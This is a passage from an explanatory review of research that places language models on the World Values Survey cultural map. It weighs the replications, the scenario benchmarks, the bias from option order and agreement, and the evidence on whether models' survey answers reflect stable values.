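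Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map, and Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten models from several developers. In June 2026 The Economist gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 models and plotted them on the same two axes. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, 24 of the 25 fell in the self-expression half, and two of those, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, lay beyond even Sweden. The exception was Talkie, which was trained on texts published before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular than the others', but it was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

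In a blog post about the chart, the investor Tunguz adds that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were at almost the same point, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the vertical axis. Neither account gives coordinates or describes the prompts or how refusals were handled, so the chart can support claims about which region a model falls in or how models are ordered, but not about the distance between them.

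All three studies report a position for GPT-4o. The table also includes two neighbouring versions of Claude, as well as DeepSeek V3.2, which appears in two other tests.

| Model | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | Self-expression side, 0.20 from Finland |
| GPT-4o | Nguyen and Ahmad | (3.66, 0.18) |
| GPT-4o | The Economist, described by Tunguz | Close to DeepSeek R1 |
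| DeepSeek V3.2 | Il Post | Unusually conservative for a Chinese model on abortion, gay marriage and gun control |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Didenko and colleagues | About average among 20 models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nguyen and Ahmad | Ninth of ten on self-expression |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Didenko and colleagues | First or second of 20 on both axes, in every role |

Nguyen and Ahmad consider the earlier result replicated. They place GPT-4o 0.45 map units from (3.35, 0.50), the reference position they take from Tao and colleagues, and the average of their ten models is 0.39 away. But the two maps use different units, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

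Individual models also vary widely around the average. The ten models' individual distances from the reference position average 2.1 units. Yi-6B is the closest, at 0.08, although its answers were among the least stable in the panel. Qwen2.5-3B is the farthest, at 3.79, and had some of the most stable answers.

These studies aren't fully independent. Nguyen and Ahmad reused the ten items and the "average human being" descriptions from Tao and colleagues, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) applies much the same procedure to open-weight models. If the items or descriptions bias the models' answers in one direction, each replication will repeat that bias.

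### Region, nearest country and order

The most consistent finding is that models lie on the self-expression side. This holds for 39 of the 40 placements in the three studies, counting GPT-4o three times. It is more reliable for models as a group than for any single model, because Gemma2-2B is only 0.5 units to the right of the average country, and a change of tone moved some models further than that.

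Claims about the nearest country are much weaker. GPT-4o was almost equally close to Finland and Andorra, so a tiny change in one answer could have reversed their order, and three other GPT models each had a different nearest country. If a model falls outside the range of real countries, even its nearest country may be far away. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may well be closest to Sweden, but it doesn't answer as Swedes do. The same group of rich and mostly secular countries recurs, but no country in it is consistently the nearest.

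A claim that one model is more secular than another is more reliable when the gap between them is larger than the effect of prompt tone. Nguyen and Ahmad put Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.21 units above GPT-4o on the vertical axis, which is less than half the average shift from a blunt tone. Qwen2.5-3B is 5.7 units above GPT-4o-mini, a gap larger than any tone effect in their data.

Models from the same developer can also be far apart. Two of the three Qwen2.5 models are more than four units above the third on the vertical axis, and the two DeepSeek models on The Economist's chart are also far apart. These gaps may be real, since the models differ in size and training, but they make it risky to describe a company's models as secular based on only one of them.

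A model's rank among the models tested is also weak evidence of its absolute position. Il Post reports that Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model in The Economist's test. When the Washington Post asked chatbots about American politics, Grok gave left-wing answers more often than right-wing ones (40 per cent against 33 per cent).

### Chinese and American models on other questions

Testing models on a different set of questions is a better check on the broad region where they are placed. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. They used 19 WVS questions that ask for a rating from 1 to 10 of how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment are, and a separate 36-item questionnaire on moral values. Only two of the 19 questions, on homosexuality and abortion,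 are also map items.

The team asked each question 20 times in each condition and averaged the answers. They then compared each model's pattern of ratings with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American WVS respondents, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

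Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings within each person and each model before comparing them, so ratings of 3, 5 and 7 count as the same pattern as 5, 7 and 9. A model's tendency to give high ratings therefore does not make it more similar to anyone, unless its ratings bunch up at the end of the scale. This avoids one of the main faults of the map, where the same tendency changes the coordinates.

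No single question accounts for the result. Removing the question on homosexuality shrank the gap by about 10 per cent, and removing the one on abortion by about 3 per cent. The pattern also appears in questions the map doesn't use, including those on corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming benefits illegally.

Haslett and colleagues conclude that all 20 models resemble Americans more, but their default WVS comparison covers only 15. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused at least one question in all 20 runs. When the prompt gave the models a nationality, 17 could be compared, and the pattern was the same.

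The study included only the United States and China, so it can't show that the United States is the closest country. A model near Finland or Australia on the map could easily be closer to the United States than to China, so these results agree with the map studies about the region but don't identify the closest country.

### The language of the questions

Haslett and colleagues also found that asking in a population's own language raised the models' similarity to that population by about 0.04, as did telling the models they had that nationality. Both effects are small compared with the gap of about 0.30.

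*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested the effect of language more widely. It used 63 questions from the WVS and a survey based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The study asked ten models these questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the final dataset has 332,640 answers.

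The prompt language changed the answers, but the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. The models resembled each other regardless of origin. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

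A model that is neutral on most items but strongly permissive on homosexuality and abortion could be hard to interpret on the map. Those two answers may account for most of its distance from the centre, so it could appear near a country whose people are moderately progressive on everything.

The prompt's language may affect answers more in some question formats than in others. In an earlier study using short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and colleagues found that changing the language often altered a model's answers more than changing the model did. In their newer benchmark, which uses scenarios, switching from English to Russian moved scores by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the smaller effect to the scenarios, but the two studies also used different models and theories of culture.

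### Scenarios instead of survey questions

Didenko and colleagues released that benchmark, GYROval, in September 2026. In each scenario, one of the two options counts as secular or as emancipative, their term for roughly the self-expression end. The benchmark combines seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of the two axes into 224 distinct scenarios, plus one accidental duplicate. A model's score is the share of its choices that count as secular or emancipative, from 0 to 1.

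The team asked whether 20 models keep the same order when conditions change. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every condition gives the same ranking and averages 1/m if m rankings are unrelated. It converts to the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

average rank correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With four roles, for example, W was 0.740 on the emancipative axis, which gives a correlation of 0.65. The table's last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest conditions for role and theme, and the average shift per model for language.

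| Condition varied | Rankings compared | Correlation, emancipative | Correlation, secular | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| English or Russian | 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | Not significant |

All of these correlations are above chance. The correlations across roles and across themes look low partly because each role and theme has its own scenarios, so even perfectly consistent models would not produce identical rankings. Didenko and colleagues estimate that such models would reach 0.80 across roles on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one. The observed correlation across roles on the secular axis is 0.35, well below 0.56, so the role changes which models look more secular.

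The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. Didenko and colleagues say that models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20, but one of their examples, T-Lite, moved by 15, ranking 19th in one role and 4th in another.

The role also changed how often models chose the counted answer. They chose it 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67 per cent when giving advice, 62 per cent when choosing for another person and 57 per cent when acting as an agent. The WVS questions on abortion and homosexuality are closest to judging someone else's behaviour, so the map may show models at their most permissive. The same model might be more cautious when acting as an agent.

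### What GYROval's rankings could be measuring

The benchmark's most serious weakness is that the options have a fixed order, with the counted answer nearly always second. In each role, the share of second options that models chose is within 0.006 of the share of counted answers, so the data can hardly distinguish a preference for secular or emancipative answers from a preference for the second answer. The second option was also slightly longer and more hedged on average, so its length or hedging, rather than the values it expresses, could also lead a model to choose it.

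The models also responded to the content. They chose the counted answer 76 per cent of the time in family scenarios and 55 per cent in scientific ones, a difference that a constant preference for second options wouldn't produce. But such a preference could still explain the ranking of models. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a stronger preference for second options than GPT-5, it would rank higher under every theme, language and temperature, and the rankings would agree.

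The study used one prompt template, without paraphrases, so it also did not test whether wording affects the results. One passage describes the results as robust to prompt wording, but the paper's list of limitations contradicts this.

Didenko and colleagues decline to put their models on the country map, because a share of choices and a country's factor score are in different units. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* does make the conversion, by stretching the probability of an answer in a scenario onto the matching survey scale. A probability of 0.7 on a ten-point item becomes

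1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3

A national average of 7.3 describes how permissive people say they are. A model could get the same score by taking the permissive side in seven out of ten mild scenarios, but it would score lower on a harder set. Its converted score therefore depends on how difficult the scenarios are, which has no equivalent in the human data.

### Removing the list of options

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, kept the ten map items but varied how freely models could answer. They asked each question with the usual options, with the options reversed, without options but with an instruction to take a clear stance, and without either the options or that instruction. GPT-4o then matched each free answer to a survey option. Its choices agreed with the authors' own in about 96 per cent of a sample of 200.

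The five models always answered as an educated, middle-class man under 50 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The experiment therefore tests how well they imitate a country's respondents and doesn't reveal the models' default positions. The table averages the five models' published scores for English prompts. A score of 100 means every answer matched the country's survey answer, and answers that were close get partial credit.

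| Country | Usual options | Reversed options | No options, clear stance | No options, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely. That fits the American figures, but the other two countries show no clear pattern. A format without answer options scored best in 10 of the 15 model-country combinations. Chance would give seven or eight, since two of the four formats have no options.

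The evidence that scores are unstable is more convincing than the evidence that they improve. Removing the options and the pressure changed a model's score for a country by 10 points on average, but reversing the order of the options changed it by 8. For GPT-4o answering as a Bangladeshi, reversing the order cut the score from 85 to 62. Each score comes from only ten answers, so changes to a few of them are enough to cause a drop that large.

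Models also sometimes take no position when they answer freely. Between 5 and 7 per cent of free answers for Germany and the United States fitted no option, often because the model replied that an AI has no opinions. When Il Post asked five chatbots about an Italian party's links to post-fascism, all five summarised the debate without taking sides, and only Mistral's gave a firm opinion on a follow-up question. A model's position on the map may therefore be based on a kind of answer that users rarely get.

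### Reliability without validity

Agreement between studies that ask the same ten items is evidence of reliability, but not of validity. To test whether the answers measure values, researchers need a different method, such as reversed questions, scenarios or observed behaviour, that should give the same result if the answers reflect values.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed questions. Personality questionnaires often include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. The study models each answer as

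answer = midpoint + direction × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

where the direction is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. If people or models differ mainly in the trait, their average answers to the two kinds of item will have a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. From that correlation ρ, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

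bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. For people, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between them. For models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, and bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. Five models answered every item with the same number.

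Biased models can also appear very reliable. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, models reached internal consistency scores of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, consistency fell almost steadily as the share of reversed items rose, and it was near zero when half were reversed.

The ten commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open-weight ones, but there were too few of them for firm conclusions. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk and leave open whether the same holds for values.

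### What such a bias would do on the map

Eight of the ten map items ask for a rating or a single choice. The table shows how two possible habits would shift a model's answers, with the options numbered as in the survey. Depending on the item, the affirmative answer is happy, trusting, has signed a petition, justifiable, important, good or proud.

| Item | Habit of affirming | Habit of choosing high numbers |
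|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Self-expression | Survival |
| Trust in people | Self-expression | Survival |
| Signing a petition | Self-expression | Survival |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | Self-expression | Self-expression |
| Importance of God | Traditional | Traditional |
| Respect for authority | Traditional | Secular |
| Justifiability of abortion | Secular | Secular |
| National pride | Traditional | Secular |

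A model that tends to agree would move toward self-expression on all four horizontal items, whatever its values, though the effect is less certain on the trust item, which offers two statements. Agreement bias alone could therefore produce the best-replicated finding about models, their placement toward self-expression. On the vertical axis, the same bias would move the model toward tradition on three of the four items and toward secularism on the other, so part of the effect would cancel.

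There is little evidence that models share such a bias, however. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts and found that in English they leaned toward "no". Turning a neutral choice between two labels into a yes/no question raised the share of "no" answers in all five. Four still leaned toward "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

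Almost all the models are in the self-expression half of the map. A general lean toward "no" would push them toward survival values instead, and a bias that differed in direction from model to model would scatter them across both halves, so neither explains this placement.

Tests across formats are less encouraging about validity. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a 2026 benchmark of ten basic values, which compared models' questionnaire answers with the values in their free-text replies to situations. For 14 model configurations, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.04. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a figure that low. By the usual correction,

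true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

so even if both tests had a poor reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.07. STONIC's values differ from the map's two axes, but the result is a warning against assuming that survey answers carry over to other tasks.

### Three readings of the evidence

On the most favourable reading, the map shows a real disposition, measured with a lot of noise. Models from different companies and countries end up in the same region, and they resemble Americans more than Chinese respondents on a measure that ignores any tendency to answer toward one end of the scale. Perhaps the best evidence is Talkie, a model trained on much older text, which answered the same questionnaire and landed where one would expect given that text. However, a weaker model might also follow survey instructions badly,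 so this one case can't establish that the disposition is real.

In four open-weight models, Didenko and colleagues computed the difference between a model's internal activity when it chose one option and when it chose the other, then added that difference to its activity while it answered scenarios from the same benchmark. This reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of the choices, depending on the model and the axis. They interpret this as evidence that the models represent values internally. But because the counted answer was nearly always second, the manipulation may only have made the model switch options. In three of the four models, it worked at the first layers, before the model could have processed much of the scenario.

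The opposite reading is that the survey itself produces the placements. Nguyen and Ahmad lean this way, and describe the Western position as more a fact about a ten-question English survey than about training data. Meyer and colleagues show that response habits alone can produce a coherent-looking profile. The two versions of Claude in the first table also fit this reading. Sonnet 4.6 was near the bottom of one panel on self-expression, while Sonnet 4.5 was at or near the top of another on what should be much the same quality. The models and panels differ, but a strong disposition should have given more consistent results across formats. The main difficulty for this reading is the direction of the results, since no known response habit would put nearly every model on the same side.

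An intermediate reading is that only a model's broad position, or its position relative to other models, is reliable. This fits GYROval, where levels shifted by a fifth of the scale but the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and the map studies, which agree on a region but not on a country. The evidence is better for broad positions, since several kinds of question place models in the same broad region. The evidence for a stable ranking comes largely from GYROval, where a tendency to choose the second option would produce the same ranking. Rerunning the benchmark with the options swapped would test this directly, and Didenko and colleagues plan to do so for some of their models.
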